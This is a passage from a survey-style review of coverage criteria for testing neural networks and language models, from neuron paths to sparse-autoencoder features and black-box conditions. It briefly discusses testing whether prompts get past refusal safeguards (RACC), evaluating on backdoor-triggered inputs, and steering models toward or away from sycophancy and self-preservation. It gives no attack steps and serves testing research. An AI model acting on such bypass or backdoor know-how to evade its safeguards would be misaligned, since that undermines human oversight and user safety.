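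Shi, Yin and Shi (2025), in *Markov model based coverage testing of deep learning software systems*, build on relevance more directly. A Markov model consists of a set of states and the probabilities of moving between them. Shi and colleagues use the critical neurons that relevance propagation identifies to build one model from the training data and one from the tests, then calculate how much the two sets of probabilities differ. According to Guo and colleagues, the criterion sorts these differences into buckets for each layer and reports the share of buckets filled. Shi and colleagues found that the score rose when they added new samples or more classes, and that higher scores were associated with finding more faults. The bucket problem remains because the score still measures degrees of difference from the training data.

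In *DeepCNP*, Liu, Luo and colleagues (2025) use decision paths to generate tests. Their tool derives the paths from the distribution of neuron outputs over the training data, not from relevance. It then alters an input until its path matches another path, which also gives the expected label. Liu and colleagues report finding more defects than earlier tools and claim to test all of a model's decision logic. That claim can only cover the paths the tool has constructed from the training data.

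Path criteria also apply to fewer kinds of network than neuron coverage does. Xie and colleagues limit theirs to classifiers without loops, because relevance propagation is harder to apply when a network processes its input over a variable number of steps. They also say that the method does not support networks that predict a quantity instead of a class, although Gerasimou and colleagues applied it to Dave-2, which predicts a steering angle. Computing time is a smaller obstacle. For 1,000 images, the structure-based score took about 9 seconds on the MNIST network, compared with less than a second for neuron coverage, and two minutes on the ImageNet network, compared with 30 seconds. These times exclude finding a path for every training image, which a tester has to do once for each trained network.

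## Coverage of causal links, concepts and learned features

Relevance propagation can show which neurons contributed to an answer, but not what those neurons represent or which rule they implement. Some researchers have therefore changed the unit that coverage counts. One proposal counts the causal links between neurons. Others count concepts a person can name, such as "robbery" or "dates".

### Causal links between neurons

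Ji, Ma and colleagues argue in *CC* (2023) that earlier criteria do not capture how one neuron influences later ones. Their criterion, Causality-Aware Coverage, counts arrows in a structural causal model of the network, a diagram in which an arrow from one neuron to another means that changing the first would change the second.

Hardly any weight in a trained network is exactly zero, so nearly every neuron has some effect on nearly every neuron in the next layer, even if most of these effects are negligible. This makes it hard to tell from the weights alone which arrows matter. Ji and colleagues instead infer the arrows from the activations that the test inputs produce. According to Kim and colleagues, the method uses statistical tests of independence, which check whether knowing one neuron's activation helps to predict another's.

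Such a test usually has to hold other neurons constant. Suppose neurons p and q both respond to red objects, and a later neuron r receives input only from p. Across varied pictures, the activations of q and r rise and fall together, although q has no effect on r. But among pictures that produce the same activation in p, r stays the same even when q changes, so the tester can rule out an arrow from q to r. If p and q always have equal activations in the tests, the tester cannot rule it out. Guo and colleagues explain that the criterion compares the inferred diagram with a reference diagram and checks which arrows the tests can falsify.

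Ji and colleagues' criterion addresses a weakness of sign-sign coverage, which can credit one neuron with a change that another neuron caused. They evaluated it on ordinary inputs, adversarial examples and backdoor inputs, which contain a hidden trigger that someone has trained the network to respond to. They report that it outperformed earlier criteria with moderate overhead. The results for adversarial and backdoor inputs are open to Kim and colleagues' objection that revealing faults is not the same as coverage.

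The criterion has a known total, since two layers of 100 neurons have at most 10,000 arrows between them. It is also closer to the decision than activation counts are, because an arrow represents an effect. But an arrow between two neurons that nobody can describe has no clear meaning, and exercising all the arrows is not the same as exercising all the rules. The max network, which returns the larger of two numbers, shows why:

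| Test | relu(x − y) | relu(y) | relu(−y) | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 1) | 2 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| (5, 1) | 4 | 1 | 0 | 5 |
| (7, 3) | 4 | 3 | 0 | 7 |
| (−1, −2) | 1 | 0 | 2 | −1 |
| (−3, −4) | 1 | 0 | 4 | −3 |

Only the first neuron changes between the first and second tests, and the output changes with it. Only the second neuron changes between the second and third tests, and only the third neuron changes between the fourth and fifth. The five tests therefore show that every neuron affects the output. But x is the larger number in all five, so none of them tests the rule "return y".

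### Names for neurons and directions

A coverage gap would be more useful to testers if they knew what the uncovered unit responds to. Huang, Sun and colleagues, in *Neuron Semantic-Guided Test Generation for Deep Neural Networks Fuzzing*, point out that testers cannot learn from existing criteria which incorrect attributes or patterns a test has triggered. Their method, NSGen, finds the critical neurons, describes in words what they respond to, and joins the descriptions into a readable decision path. For a photograph of a flower, such a path might contain "yellow petals" and "round centre". NSGen then alters test images and uses the paths to judge how similar each altered image is to the original.

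Huang and colleagues tested this on three image classifiers and four collections of images, comparing it with 12 coverage criteria as guides for the search. NSGen triggered 21.4% to 61.2% more faults than the best existing criterion. This is good evidence that the paths help a test generator, but not that the descriptions are right. If NSGen labelled every "petal" neuron "wheel", the altered image's path would differ from the original's just as much. The method also does not report what share of the network's named properties the tests have covered.

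For language models, researchers often look for directions instead of neurons. A direction is a weighted combination of many activations, and an input's score on it shows how strongly that combination is present. *RACC* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses directions to measure how well a set of prompts tests whether a model refuses harmful requests. The paper argues that older criteria are poorly suited to this because most neurons have nothing to do with safety, and because recording every neuron's range over the training data is impractical for a model with billions of parameters.

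They start with a small calibration set of harmful prompts and record the activations in one layer. Principal component analysis then finds the directions along which these activations vary most. The score of a test prompt x on direction j is

$$f_j(x) = v_j^{\top}\,(h(x) - \mu_0)$$

where h(x) is the list of activations, μ₀ is the average over the calibration prompts, and v_j is the direction. If a layer has two neurons, the difference from the average is (3, 1) and the direction is (0.8, 0.6), the score is 0.8 × 3 + 0.6 × 1 = 3. Six criteria then measure how well the test prompts cover individual directions and combinations of them.

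Wei and colleagues wanted coverage scores to rise when a prompt gets past a model's safeguards, but not when a prompt is harmless or rewords an earlier prompt. They report that their criteria meet these requirements and that criteria based on neurons do not. Kim and colleagues' objection also applies to the requirement that successful attacks raise the score.

The tester chooses the number of directions, so the total is known, but what each direction represents is less certain. The calibration set as a whole is about harmful requests, but the analysis does not attach a concept to each direction. One direction may combine a topic with something irrelevant, such as the length of the prompt. The score can also miss topics that are absent from the calibration set. If the set contains no prompts about fraud, for example, there may be no direction for fraud, and a test suite that leaves fraud out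 could still score highly.

### How a sparse autoencoder finds features

Many neurons respond to several unrelated things. Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, give the usual explanation that a language model represents more features than it has directions, so the features have to overlap. The most ambitious attempt to obtain units with a meaning uses a sparse autoencoder, a second network meant to separate these features. In the basic method, described in *Navigating the Concept Space of Language Models* (2026), researchers train the autoencoder on a large collection of activations while the language model stays frozen.

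The autoencoder has two parts. The encoder turns a list of activations x into a much longer list z, with one number per feature, and the decoder tries to rebuild the original activations from z. In the version that Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Less is Enough*, describe, both parts use the same table of weights W:

$$z = \text{relu}(xW), \qquad \hat{x} = zW^{\top}$$

Training adjusts W to make the following quantity small:

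$$\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert z \rVert_1$$

The first term measures the error in the rebuilt activations. The second adds up the feature values, so it penalises using many features at once. λ sets the size of the penalty. Some versions, including the one Li, Wu and colleagues use, instead keep only a fixed number of the strongest features and set the rest to zero.

Suppose a layer has two neurons and the dictionary contains three features, with directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). For the activations (3, 4), the encoder gives the features values of 3, 4 and 5. If it keeps only the strongest, the decoder multiplies 5 by (0.6, 0.8) and gets back exactly (3, 4), so one active feature has replaced two active neurons. Li, Wu and colleagues use a dictionary of 65,536 features, of which at most 20 are active for each token (a word or part of a word).

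The features come without names, so Li, Wu and colleagues name each one by collecting the ten short passages of text that activate it most and asking a language model, GPT-4o-mini, what the passages have in common. They allow the answer "Cannot Tell" and use a separate conversation with the model to check whether its summary fits the passages. One feature responded to questions about whom to rob or burgle, another to requests for help cheating in exams, and a third to the word "According".

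### Coverage as a share of features

*Less is Enough* is about training data, but its definition of coverage would work equally well for tests. Li, Wu and colleagues choose a task, such as detecting toxic requests, and ask GPT-4o-mini which features are relevant to it. A text activates a feature if the feature's value passes a threshold on at least one token. Feature activation coverage is then

$$\text{FAC} = \frac{\text{number of relevant features that the dataset activates}}{\text{number of relevant features that a reference collection activates}}$$

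A relevant feature is missing if it occurs in the reference collection but not in the original dataset. For each missing feature, a language model writes candidate texts from the feature's description. Li, Wu and colleagues pick one text that activates the feature strongly and one that activates it weakly, then use the pair as examples for writing more texts. They keep only the new texts that activate the feature and train a model on them.

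They compared the results with seven other ways of generating training data, using the same number of texts for each:

| Task | Baseline | Best other method | Missing features targeted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting toxic requests (precision-recall score) | 39.0 | 58.8 | 62.6 |
| Predicting which answer people prefer (accuracy) | 62.9 | 72.8 | 76.2 |
| Steering a model towards or away from sycophancy | 16.7 | 21.3 | 40.7 |
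| Steering a model towards or away from self-preservation | −2.0 | 23.3 | 40.0 |
| Following instructions (wins against GPT-4-Turbo) | 1.8% | 11.1% | 21.3% |

The steering results are the least certain because the method kept only three new texts for these tasks and the scores of some other methods varied greatly between runs. Across datasets, the correlation between feature coverage and performance ranged from 0.72 for following instructions to 0.95 for detecting toxic requests.

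Li, Wu and colleagues also ran controls on toxicity detection. Choosing texts to cover clusters of similar activations raised the score from 39.0 to 45.6, targeting randomly chosen features raised it to 50.6, and targeting missing relevant features raised it to 62.6. Features therefore seem to be more useful units than clusters. But the random features did not have to be relevant to toxicity, so the comparison does not show how much of the gain from 50.6 to 62.6 came from filling gaps rather than from choosing relevant features. In another experiment, covering more of the missing features improved performance even when every dataset contained 200 new texts, so the improvement did not come from dataset size alone.

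The coverage figures are easy to misread because the formula's total includes every relevant feature in the reference collection, but the published percentages match shares of the missing features only. The 81.8% for toxicity equals 175 out of 214 missing features, and the 80% for sycophancy equals four out of five. As with neuron coverage, the score also depends on the threshold. For toxicity, it falls from 81.8% at a threshold of 0 to 45.8% at 1 and 40.7% at 2.

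The experiments show that feature coverage can help someone choose training data. They do not address whether tests that activate more features also find more faults.

### What "exact by construction" means

Li, Wu and colleagues prove that their measure is "exact by construction", while coverage based on clusters is only an approximation. For example, if the robbery and exam-cheating features usually occur in the same cluster, a dataset that mentions only cheating would reach that cluster, and a tester counting clusters would wrongly mark robbery as covered. Checking the robbery feature directly avoids this mistake.

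The proof that counting features measures coverage exactly follows from the definition, because a feature counts as covered if at least one text activates it, and the measure records whether that happened. Neuron coverage is exact in the same sense, because it records which neurons passed the threshold. If coverage were defined in terms of clusters instead, counting clusters would be exact and counting features would be an approximation.

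The proof therefore relates the score to the dictionary but doesn't establish how the dictionary relates to the model's decision logic. For example, a dictionary with one feature for each of the max network's three neurons reproduces the activations perfectly and never needs more than two features at a time. Feature coverage is then the same as neuron coverage, so it too can reach 100% even if no input tests the rule "return y".

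A claim about decision logic would need evidence that the features affect the answer in the way their names suggest. Autoencoder training does not ensure this, because it optimizes for reconstructing activations, not for identifying rules. Liu and Deng add that a name based on the texts that most strongly activate a feature describes when the feature is active, not what changes when it is absent.

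They test the second point by setting one feature to zero and leaving the rest unchanged. In Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B, they chose features whose directions pointed to a coherent group of words, such as "cold", "frozen" and "ice". Removing such a feature changed the score of its top word more than removing a comparable feature without such a group did in 88% to 100% of comparisons, depending on the model and layer. In the two Gemma models they studied, about a quarter of features met their criteria for a coherent group, though this share depends on their cut-offs. A coverage criterion could use the same intervention and count a feature only when removing it changes the answer, much as MC/DC requires a condition to change its decision.

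### How naming errors change the score

Feature coverage depends on the names given to features. Relevance labels determine which features count toward the total, and the descriptions guide whoever writes new texts or tests to fill the gaps.

Suppose 100 features are relevant to a task and the tests activate 80 of them, so coverage is 80%. If the language model also labels 20 irrelevant features as relevant, and the tests activate none of these, coverage falls to 80 out of 120, or 67%. If it fails to label the 20 relevant features that the tests missed, coverage rises to 100%. The second error is worse for a tester because it hides the fact that 20 relevant features are untested.

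In *Less is Enough*, two people checked a sample of the features that GPT-4o-mini had labelled relevant. Depending on the task, they agreed that 84% to 86% were relevant and 4% to 6% were not, and the rest were unclear. Because the sample included only features the model had selected, the check could not find relevant features the model had missed.

Li, Wu and colleagues also introduced errors on purpose. Coverage here is the share of missing features that the new texts activate, and overlap compares the list of missing features with the original list:

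| Error introduced | Overlap with original list | Coverage | Toxicity score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 81.8% | 62.6 |
| 10% of relevance labels reversed | 82.1% | 77.1% | 61.6 |
| 20% of relevance labels reversed | 66.5% | 72.9% | 59.7 |
| 20% of descriptions swapped for others | 100% | 70.6% | 58.9 |

They emphasise that performance remained fairly stable, and even the lowest score is slightly above the best rival's 58.8. The change in the list of gaps matters more to someone interpreting a coverage score. With one label in five reversed, the list differs considerably from the original, and a tester would have no correct list to compare it with.

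### Finding gaps in benchmarks

*Uncovering Competency Gaps in Large Language Models and Their Benchmarks* (Bohacek, Scherrer and colleagues, 2025) uses features in the way closest to ordinary test coverage. Bohacek and colleagues run benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions for language models, through a model with an existing sparse autoencoder. They measure the average activation of each feature, which they call a concept, and divide it by the average over all concepts, so a concept with average coverage scores 1. They label a concept missing if its average score over a group of benchmarks is close to zero.

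For Llama 3.1 8B and ten well-known benchmarks, 314 concepts, or about 1%, were missing. They included "Regulatory classification and compliance requirements" and "The assistant explaining why it needs more information". A tester can write new questions from descriptions like these, but not from an unnamed neuron or an empty bucket of path similarity. The method also showed that SWE-Bench, a programming benchmark, contained little about compilation or computer security, which fits the software projects its tasks come from.

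A percentage of the whole dictionary would be much less useful, because it would count irrelevant concepts as gaps, such as football in a mathematics test. Nine of the ten benchmarks missed at least 30% of the concepts. When Bohacek and colleagues asked a language model which of Llama's concepts were relevant to each benchmark, the share ranged from 4.9% to 34.5%. The number of concepts a benchmark should cover therefore depends on another set of automatic judgements.

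Bohacek and colleagues also caution that activating a concept does not mean the model is competent at it, so they combine activation with the model's results on the questions. Even then, a low score may only mean that a concept tends to occur in difficult questions. Their method cannot find gaps in concepts that are missing from the dictionary, just as code coverage cannot reveal a requirement that nobody implemented.

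### Splitting one feature into three

A dictionary can divide the same subject broadly or finely. Bohacek and colleagues found that Llama's autoencoder had a concept for "Explaining time requirements and duration", while the nearest match in the smaller dictionary for another model, Gemma 2, was "Dates and numeric sequences". Either division may be reasonable, but the choice affects the coverage score.

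As an invented example, suppose a dictionary for one model has five features: time, money, places, food and weather. A second dictionary for the same model splits time into dates, clock times and durations, and so has seven features. Three test suites then get these scores:

| Test suite | Five features | Seven features |
|---|---|---|
| A: a date, a clock time and a duration | 1 of 5 (20%) | 3 of 7 (43%) |
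| B: a sum of money and a place | 2 of 5 (40%) | 2 of 7 (29%) |
| C: a date only | 1 of 5 (20%) | 1 of 7 (14%) |

Switching from the first dictionary to the second more than doubles suite A's score and lowers suite B's, although the model and the tests stay the same. B ranks ahead of A with the first dictionary and behind it with the second. Reporting which dictionary a score is based on would prevent some confusion, but would not settle which suite is more thorough.

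The finer dictionary is useful to a tester because it shows that suite C contains no durations. The split between dates and durations corresponds to a real difference in decision logic if the model handles them by different rules; otherwise it only adds to the total. A tester cannot tell which is the case from the dictionary alone, and *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) notes that there are no correct labels for judging an autoencoder's features.

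The researcher chooses the size of the dictionary. Li, Wu and colleagues tried sizes from 16,384 to 131,072 features and found that the toxicity score changed only from 59.7 to 62.7. The method for choosing training data is therefore not very sensitive to dictionary size, but this does not make coverage percentages from different dictionaries comparable. Bohacek and colleagues add that a full dictionary includes near-duplicates, so a subject with several copies counts several times.

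Few other studies so far use learned features to measure test suites, and no published criterion appears to count circuits, small parts of a network that each carry out one identifiable computation. Circuits could connect features to the answer, which a list of active features does not. Li, Wu and colleagues also suspect, from preliminary results on mathematics and programming problems, that features from a single layer are not enough for complex reasoning that depends on circuits across several layers. But calculating the percentage of circuits a test suite covers would require a complete list of the model's circuits, and the result would again depend on where researchers drew the boundaries between them.

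## The case for measuring coverage outside the network

Developers of a pedestrian detector can list conditions in which it has to work, such as rain, darkness and people half hidden by parked cars, even though nobody can list the rules inside it. Coverage can then be measured as the share of those conditions that appear in at least one test. Such criteria are black-box in the software tester's sense, because they need only a model's inputs and sometimes its outputs.

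### Combinations of conditions

Some errors occur only when two conditions are present together, as with the clown whose red nose causes a network to detect a car. Testers can account for this by counting combinations of conditions. *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2022) defines combinatorial coverage as the proportion of valid t-way combinations of values that appear in a set of inputs, where t is the number of conditions considered together.

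Suppose photographs vary in three ways: the animal is a dog or a cat, the background is grass or a sofa, and the light is daylight or a lamp. For t = 2, there are 12 pairs of values. Two photographs, one of a dog on grass in daylight and one of a cat on a sofa by lamplight, cover six of the pairs, or 50%. A dog on a sofa is one of the missing pairs, so a tester could photograph that next. Four well-chosen photographs cover all 12 pairs, while covering every combination of all three values takes eight.

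The percentage depends on how the tester defines the conditions. *M$^3$-Test* (2026), which alters both the image and the wording when testing models that answer questions about pictures, notes that this choice determines what full coverage guarantees. If images and text each have three types of alteration at two strengths, a tester who treats "image alteration" and "text alteration" as two conditions needs 36 tests for full two-way coverage. Treating type and strength as separate conditions reduces this to nine. Both suites score 100%, but the smaller one leaves out 27 of the 36 full combinations.

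### Input distribution coverage

For many kinds of input, nobody has a complete list of conditions. In *Input Distribution Coverage*, Dola, Dwyer and Soffa (2023) derive one from the training data with a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses each input into a few numbers and learns to rebuild the input from them. Each number is meant to capture one way the inputs vary, such as the size or position of an object. The variational autoencoder learns from the inputs, whereas a sparse autoencoder learns from the activations of the model under test.

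The method first discards unrealistic tests. *Distribution-Aware Testing of Neural Networks Using Generative Models* (2021) shows why this matters: adding invalid inputs raised a network's coverage from 69.2% to 80.8%, although such inputs reveal little about how the network does its job. The autoencoder then compresses the remaining tests, and the method ignores any factor that hardly varies and divides the range of each of the others into intervals. Coverage is

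$$\frac{\text{number of feasible } t\text{-way combinations of intervals that the tests reach}}{\text{number of feasible } t\text{-way combinations of intervals}}$$

A combination is feasible if it is not too improbable under the autoencoder's model of the data.

Dola and colleagues illustrate this with dSprites, a collection of simple white shapes on a black background. Each image has 4,096 pixels but varies in only five ways: shape, size, rotation, and horizontal and vertical position. Dividing each factor into four intervals gives 20 single values to cover. Of four test images, the method discards one that is entirely black. The other three reach 11 values, so coverage is 55%. The autoencoder can also work in reverse to generate images for the missing values, and two such images raised coverage to 100%. *Generating Diverse and Rare Inputs for Neural Networks* (Dola, McDaniel and colleagues,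 2024) later used combinations of these factors to generate whole test sets, including rare inputs.

Because the true features of dSprites are known, we can check whether the score rises with variety or only with the number of tests. In 585 of 750 comparisons, adding images with a new feature value raised three-way coverage more than adding about nine times as many images without one. The exception was rotation, partly because a square looks the same after a quarter turn. For ordinary classifiers, the rank correlation between coverage and the number of misclassified images was at least 0.99. This is much weaker evidence, because each test suite contained the previous one plus more images, so neither number could fall.

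The factors don't always correspond to anything a person would name. *Manifold for Machine Learning Assurance* (2020), which proposed an earlier version of the idea, gives the thickness of a handwritten digit as an example of a factor but says that nobody controls which features the autoencoder learns. The score also depends on the autoencoder. Dola and colleagues tried four on the CIFAR-10 images, which kept between 11 and 63 factors and gave different coverage for the same tests. The method also measures only inputs that resemble the training data, as *TEASMA* (2023) notes. If that data contains no snow, tests in snow may add nothing to the score, even if snow is likely where the system will operate.

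### Conditions with probabilities

Developers of driverless vehicles use an operational design domain to specify the conditions, such as roads, weather and times of day, in which the system must work properly. Wiesbrock (2026), in *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains*, argues that covering every condition is not enough and that each kind of situation should also have a probability, because a network will always make some errors and testers need to know how often.

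Wiesbrock's example is a classifier that recognises 95% of cats and 85% of dogs. Two testers each use 1,000 photographs, and both cover cats and dogs:

| Photographs | Dogs | Cats | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| First tester | 100 | 900 | 94% |
| Second tester | 900 | 100 | 86% |
| In proportion to dogs and cats in Germany | 429 | 571 | 90.7% |

If the customer in Germany was promised 90%, one tester would approve the classifier and the other would reject it. Either tester could correct the result by weighting dogs by 3/7 and cats by 4/7.

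Probabilities also give testers a point at which to stop, which many coverage criteria for networks lack. If the tester draws situations at random according to their probabilities, the number of tests needed is roughly

$$n \ge \left(\frac{z}{d}\right)^2 \hat{p}$$

where p̂ is the failure rate, d is the acceptable margin of error, and z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. Measuring a failure rate of 1% to within half a percentage point takes about 1,540 tests. For a failure rate of one in a million, measured to within half of that, it takes about 15 million, and Wiesbrock recommends generating such tests by simulation.

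An average failure rate can hide a serious failure. Wiesbrock imagines a system that is allowed to miss a person on a railway track at most once in 10⁸ cases. If it misses light-skinned people once in 10¹⁰ cases and dark-skinned people twice in 10⁸, the average for equal numbers of both is about one in 10⁸. The system then roughly meets the limit overall but misses dark-skinned people at twice the allowed rate. To detect this, the tester has to list skin colour as a condition and check each group separately.

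Someone also has to decide how finely to divide the situations. Wiesbrock would keep dividing them until the failure rate is likely to be the same throughout each class, so that one test is good evidence about others in its class. Li, Cao and colleagues identified a similar assumption behind coverage for programs. Wiesbrock admits that testers can hardly achieve such uniform classes systematically, but reports that even rough probabilities worked better than combinatorial selection in earlier experiments.

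Goldman and Tsotsos (2024) argue in *Statistical Challenges with Dataset Construction* that in many domains nobody can assemble a representative set of test images, because people choose images by convenience and control for only a few of the ways images differ. They cite evidence that classifiers trained on ImageNet and CIFAR-10 did much worse on new test sets collected in the same way as the originals. They allow for exceptions, such as a hospital that keeps every X-ray it takes for a year. Probability estimates are likely to be least reliable for rare, dangerous situations, which matter most for safety.

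### Requirements in a prompt

When a language model writes a program from a description, the description itself lists what to test. Tambon, Chenouard and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Coverage Adequacy*, split it into requirements and use a language model to judge which requirements each test checks. They adjust the model's attention, the weights that determine how much each part of the text influences the rest, to emphasise one requirement at a time. A test T covers requirement R_i if the emphasis makes the test less surprising to the model:

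$$H(T \mid \text{prompt with } R_i \text{ emphasised}) - H(T \mid \text{prompt}) < \tau$$

H is the average negative log probability that the model assigns to each token, so it is high when those probabilities are low. The threshold τ is zero or slightly negative. Prompt coverage is the share of requirements that at least one test covers.

Tambon and colleagues ask the model whether the test follows from the requirements and measure its surprise at a single token that means yes. In an invented example, emphasising one requirement raises the probability of that token from 0.6 to 0.8, so surprise falls from 0.51 to 0.22. The change of −0.29 is below the threshold τ = −0.1, so the test covers the requirement. If emphasising another requirement lowers the probability to 0.5, surprise rises and the test does not cover that requirement.

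One of their prompts asks for a function that averages the whole numbers from n to m, rounds the result and converts it to binary, and returns −1 if n is greater than m. Tests with (1, 5) and (7, 13) cover the first two requirements. If the program has no code for the third, these tests still run every line, so statement coverage is 100%. Prompt coverage shows that the third requirement is untested, and the tester only has to add a case such as (7, 5).

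Tambon and colleagues then had a language model write extra tests for faulty programs, guided by either kind of coverage:

| Benchmark | Faults found with prompt coverage | Faults found with code coverage |
|---|---|---|
| HumanEval+ | 43 of 88 (48.9%) | 16 of 88 (18.2%) |
| LiveCodeBench | 39 of 68 (57.4%) | 16 of 68 (23.5%) |

The two conditions differed in what the model saw as well as in the coverage criterion. With code coverage, it saw the faulty program with its unexecuted lines marked, and with prompt coverage, it saw the description with its uncovered requirements marked. On HumanEval+, the tests guided by code coverage made 54 of the faulty programs behave differently from a correct one but correctly identified only 16 as wrong. The model may have copied some expected answers from the faulty code. A version with the description but no marks would show how much the coverage information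 contributed. The experiment also tests programs that a language model wrote, not the language model.

### Documents that a system retrieves

Many systems based on language models look up information before they answer. They divide a collection of documents into short passages, or chunks, and give the language model the few chunks that best match the user's question. Kim, Pasini and Tonella (2026), in *Testing Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems with Chunk Coverage*, count how much of the collection a set of questions reaches:

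$$\text{chunk coverage} = \frac{\text{number of chunks that at least one question retrieves}}{\text{number of chunks in the collection}}$$

If every question retrieves the same three chunks out of 100, coverage is 3%, even if all the answers are excellent. A tester can read an unused chunk and either write a question about it or decide it is irrelevant.

They tested the criterion on one collection of patient records and four of financial documents. To reach half of the attainable coverage, random selection needed on average 1.7 times as many questions as choosing questions that would retrieve new chunks. But all the available questions together retrieved only 13% to 38% of the chunks. For the patient records, a language model wrote 1,709 questions aimed at unused chunks, and these still reached only about a quarter of the 2,160 chunks, so a gap that people can read is not always easy to fill.

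Kim, Pasini and Tonella also report that selecting questions by coverage gave a 10% to 25% improvement in a measure of how early testing finds faults. Part of this improvement follows from their definition of a fault. They count two failed questions as the same fault if the questions retrieve nearly the same chunks, so choosing questions that retrieve new chunks tends to produce different faults. Chunk coverage also measures only retrieval, so it would not change if the language model received a chunk and ignored it.

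### Regions near a decision boundary

A halfway approach uses the network's answers to decide which inputs to count. A classifier's decision boundary separates inputs it puts in different classes. *Targeted Deep Learning System Boundary Testing* (2024) argues that testers should concentrate on boundaries between classes that share features, such as the digits 5 and 6, because small changes to inputs there can cause errors.

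Kao and colleagues describe ADEPT's version of boundary coverage, which uses bisection to look for boundary points between pairs of classes. For example, a tester could take one image that the network classifies as a 5 and one that it classifies as a 6, try a blend halfway between them, and keep halving the section in which the classification changes. Ten rounds narrow that section to about a thousandth of the original distance. Ten digits make 45 pairs of classes, and a tester can understand a gap such as "few tests near the boundary between 5 and 6".

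This kind of coverage depends on the model, so two networks with different boundaries can get different scores from the same tests. But it does not explain why a boundary lies where it does, and a blend of two digits may look like neither. Duan, Che and Yang (2026) go further inside the network in *Testing Neural Networks via Bayesian-Guided Exploration of Decision Landscapes*, using an explanation method to find the parts of an image that most influence the answer and then changing only those parts. Their tool found more failures, and more varied ones, than other white-box tools with the same budget. However, its choice of regions relies on the explanation method, as path coverage relies on relevance propagation.

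### Two models with the same score

With criteria defined outside the network, people know what each unit means. This is the condition these criteria meet best and activation counts fail most clearly. A tester can act on a gap such as "no dogs on sofas" or "nobody tested n greater than m". The total number of units is usually known too, although some may be unreachable. However, these criteria are not tied to how the model reaches its decision. Except for boundary coverage, they give every model the same score on the same inputs, though for chunk coverage this holds only among language models that use the same retriever.

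This matters when a model relies on a shortcut, a pattern that usually accompanies the right answer but isn't what the model is supposed to recognise. Goldman and Tsotsos give the example of a model that detects ships by the water around them. As an invented case with numbers, suppose model A recognises dogs and cats by their appearance and is right 90% of the time on any background. Model B ignores the animal and answers "dog" for grass and "cat" for a sofa. A tester tries both on 1,000 photographs:

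| Photographs | Number | A correct | B correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog on grass | 450 | 405 | 450 |
| Dog on sofa | 50 | 45 | 0 |
| Cat on sofa | 450 | 405 | 450 |
| Cat on grass | 50 | 45 | 0 |
| Total | 1,000 | 900 | 900 |

All four combinations of animal and background appear, so coverage is 100% for both models, and both are 90% accurate. If customers photograph each animal equally often on grass and on sofas, model A stays 90% accurate, but model B's accuracy drops to 50%.

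The tester can find the problem by looking at the results for each combination of animal and background, because B gets every dog on a sofa wrong. But this works only because the tester listed background as a condition. If the tester had listed only the animal, each model would have 450 of 500 dogs right and 450 of 500 cats right, and the tester could not tell them apart. Goldman and Tsotsos conclude that test sets cannot rule out shortcuts and recommend examining how a model makes decisions. Neuron coverage might differ between A and B, but a tester who doesn't know what the neurons represent still could not tell which score belonged to the model with the shortcut.

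A defender of outside coverage can reply that users need a system to meet its requirements, whatever rules it follows. If the requirement is 90% accuracy for each animal on each background, B fails, and testers can find this out without looking inside it. But if every photograph it receives in use will show a dog on grass or a cat on a sofa, B is the better product. Wiesbrock's proposal fits this view, since the customer's list of situations and their probabilities can itself serve as the requirements document that the tester checks the system against.

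The reply is convincing for conditions that someone has written down, but weaker for those nobody thought of. An engineer reading the code of a stop-light monitor can notice that it will report red in a power cut, even if no requirement mentions power cuts. Nobody can read model B's weights this way and notice that it uses the background.

### Judgements that come from another model

Two of these methods also reintroduce part of the problem they were meant to avoid, because they use a second learned model to define or count the units. Input distribution coverage depends on an autoencoder whose factors may have no clear meaning. Dola and colleagues do not consider this an obstacle, since the score can be computed without naming them. Unnamed factors are enough for measuring variety, but a tester who wants to know what is missing has to look at images from the uncovered intervals and guess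 what they have in common.

Prompt coverage starts with requirements in plain language, but it uses a language model to determine whether a test covers them, and the result depends on which model is used. For suites of three tests on HumanEval+, full prompt coverage was associated with a 39-point higher chance of finding a fault than no coverage when measured with Qwen2.5-Coder, and a 15-point higher chance when measured with Gemma 3. Tambon and colleagues acknowledge that attention may not reflect a model's reasoning.

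These judgements are still easier to check than the meaning of a neuron. Anyone who reads the prompt can see that the test (7, 5) checks the requirement to return −1, and can correct the language model if it gets this wrong. Operational design domains and chunk coverage need less interpretation, because people write the list of situations themselves and the system records which chunks it retrieved.

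## Does higher coverage go with finding more faults?

A coverage number that nobody can interpret would still be useful if test suites with higher scores reliably exposed more faults, because a tester could aim for a high score without knowing what any neuron does. For programs, Inozemtseva and Holmes found that coverage only weakly predicts how many faults a suite finds when suites of the same size are compared. For neural networks, most of the evidence comes from image classifiers, but two studies have now tested language models.

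### Errors and harmless typos

The newest evidence comes from experiments by Ren and colleagues. They tested models from 2018 to 2023, including BERT, GPT-2, T5 and Llama 2. The largest has about 7 billion parameters, and the models are several generations behind current ones. The coverage criteria include neuron coverage, k-multisection coverage, two versions of NLC and causality-aware coverage. Counting different settings, they tested 11 versions of the criteria on each of three types of model, for a total of 33 configurations.

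The main experiment separates the effect of errors from the effect of altering the text. It starts with 5,000 texts that a model classifies correctly and adds one of two sets of 5,000 altered copies. In one set the alterations change the model's answer, and in the other they don't. For example, when a model judges whether two questions mean the same thing, misspelling "How" as "Htow" leaves its answer unchanged, but misspelling "medicine" as "medicwne" makes it answer wrongly. Both enlarged suites contain 10,000 texts, half of them altered, so they differ mainly in whether the altered texts cause errors.

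Without the harmless alterations, the results would have looked impressive. Adding adversarial examples to the original texts raised Llama 2's neuron boundary coverage from 45% to between 62% and 68%, depending on the attack. But harmless noise did almost as much. These are the average increases for decoder-only models, the type that includes GPT-2 and Llama:

| Criterion | Added by harmless noise (points) | Added by errors (points) |
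|---|---|---|
| Neuron coverage (threshold 0.75) | 1.9 | 4.1 |
| k-multisection (k = 100) | 3.8 | 4.2 |
| Neuron boundary | 21.6 | 22.1 |
| Strong neuron activation | 21.8 | 22.6 |
| Causality-aware | 0.1 | 0.6 |

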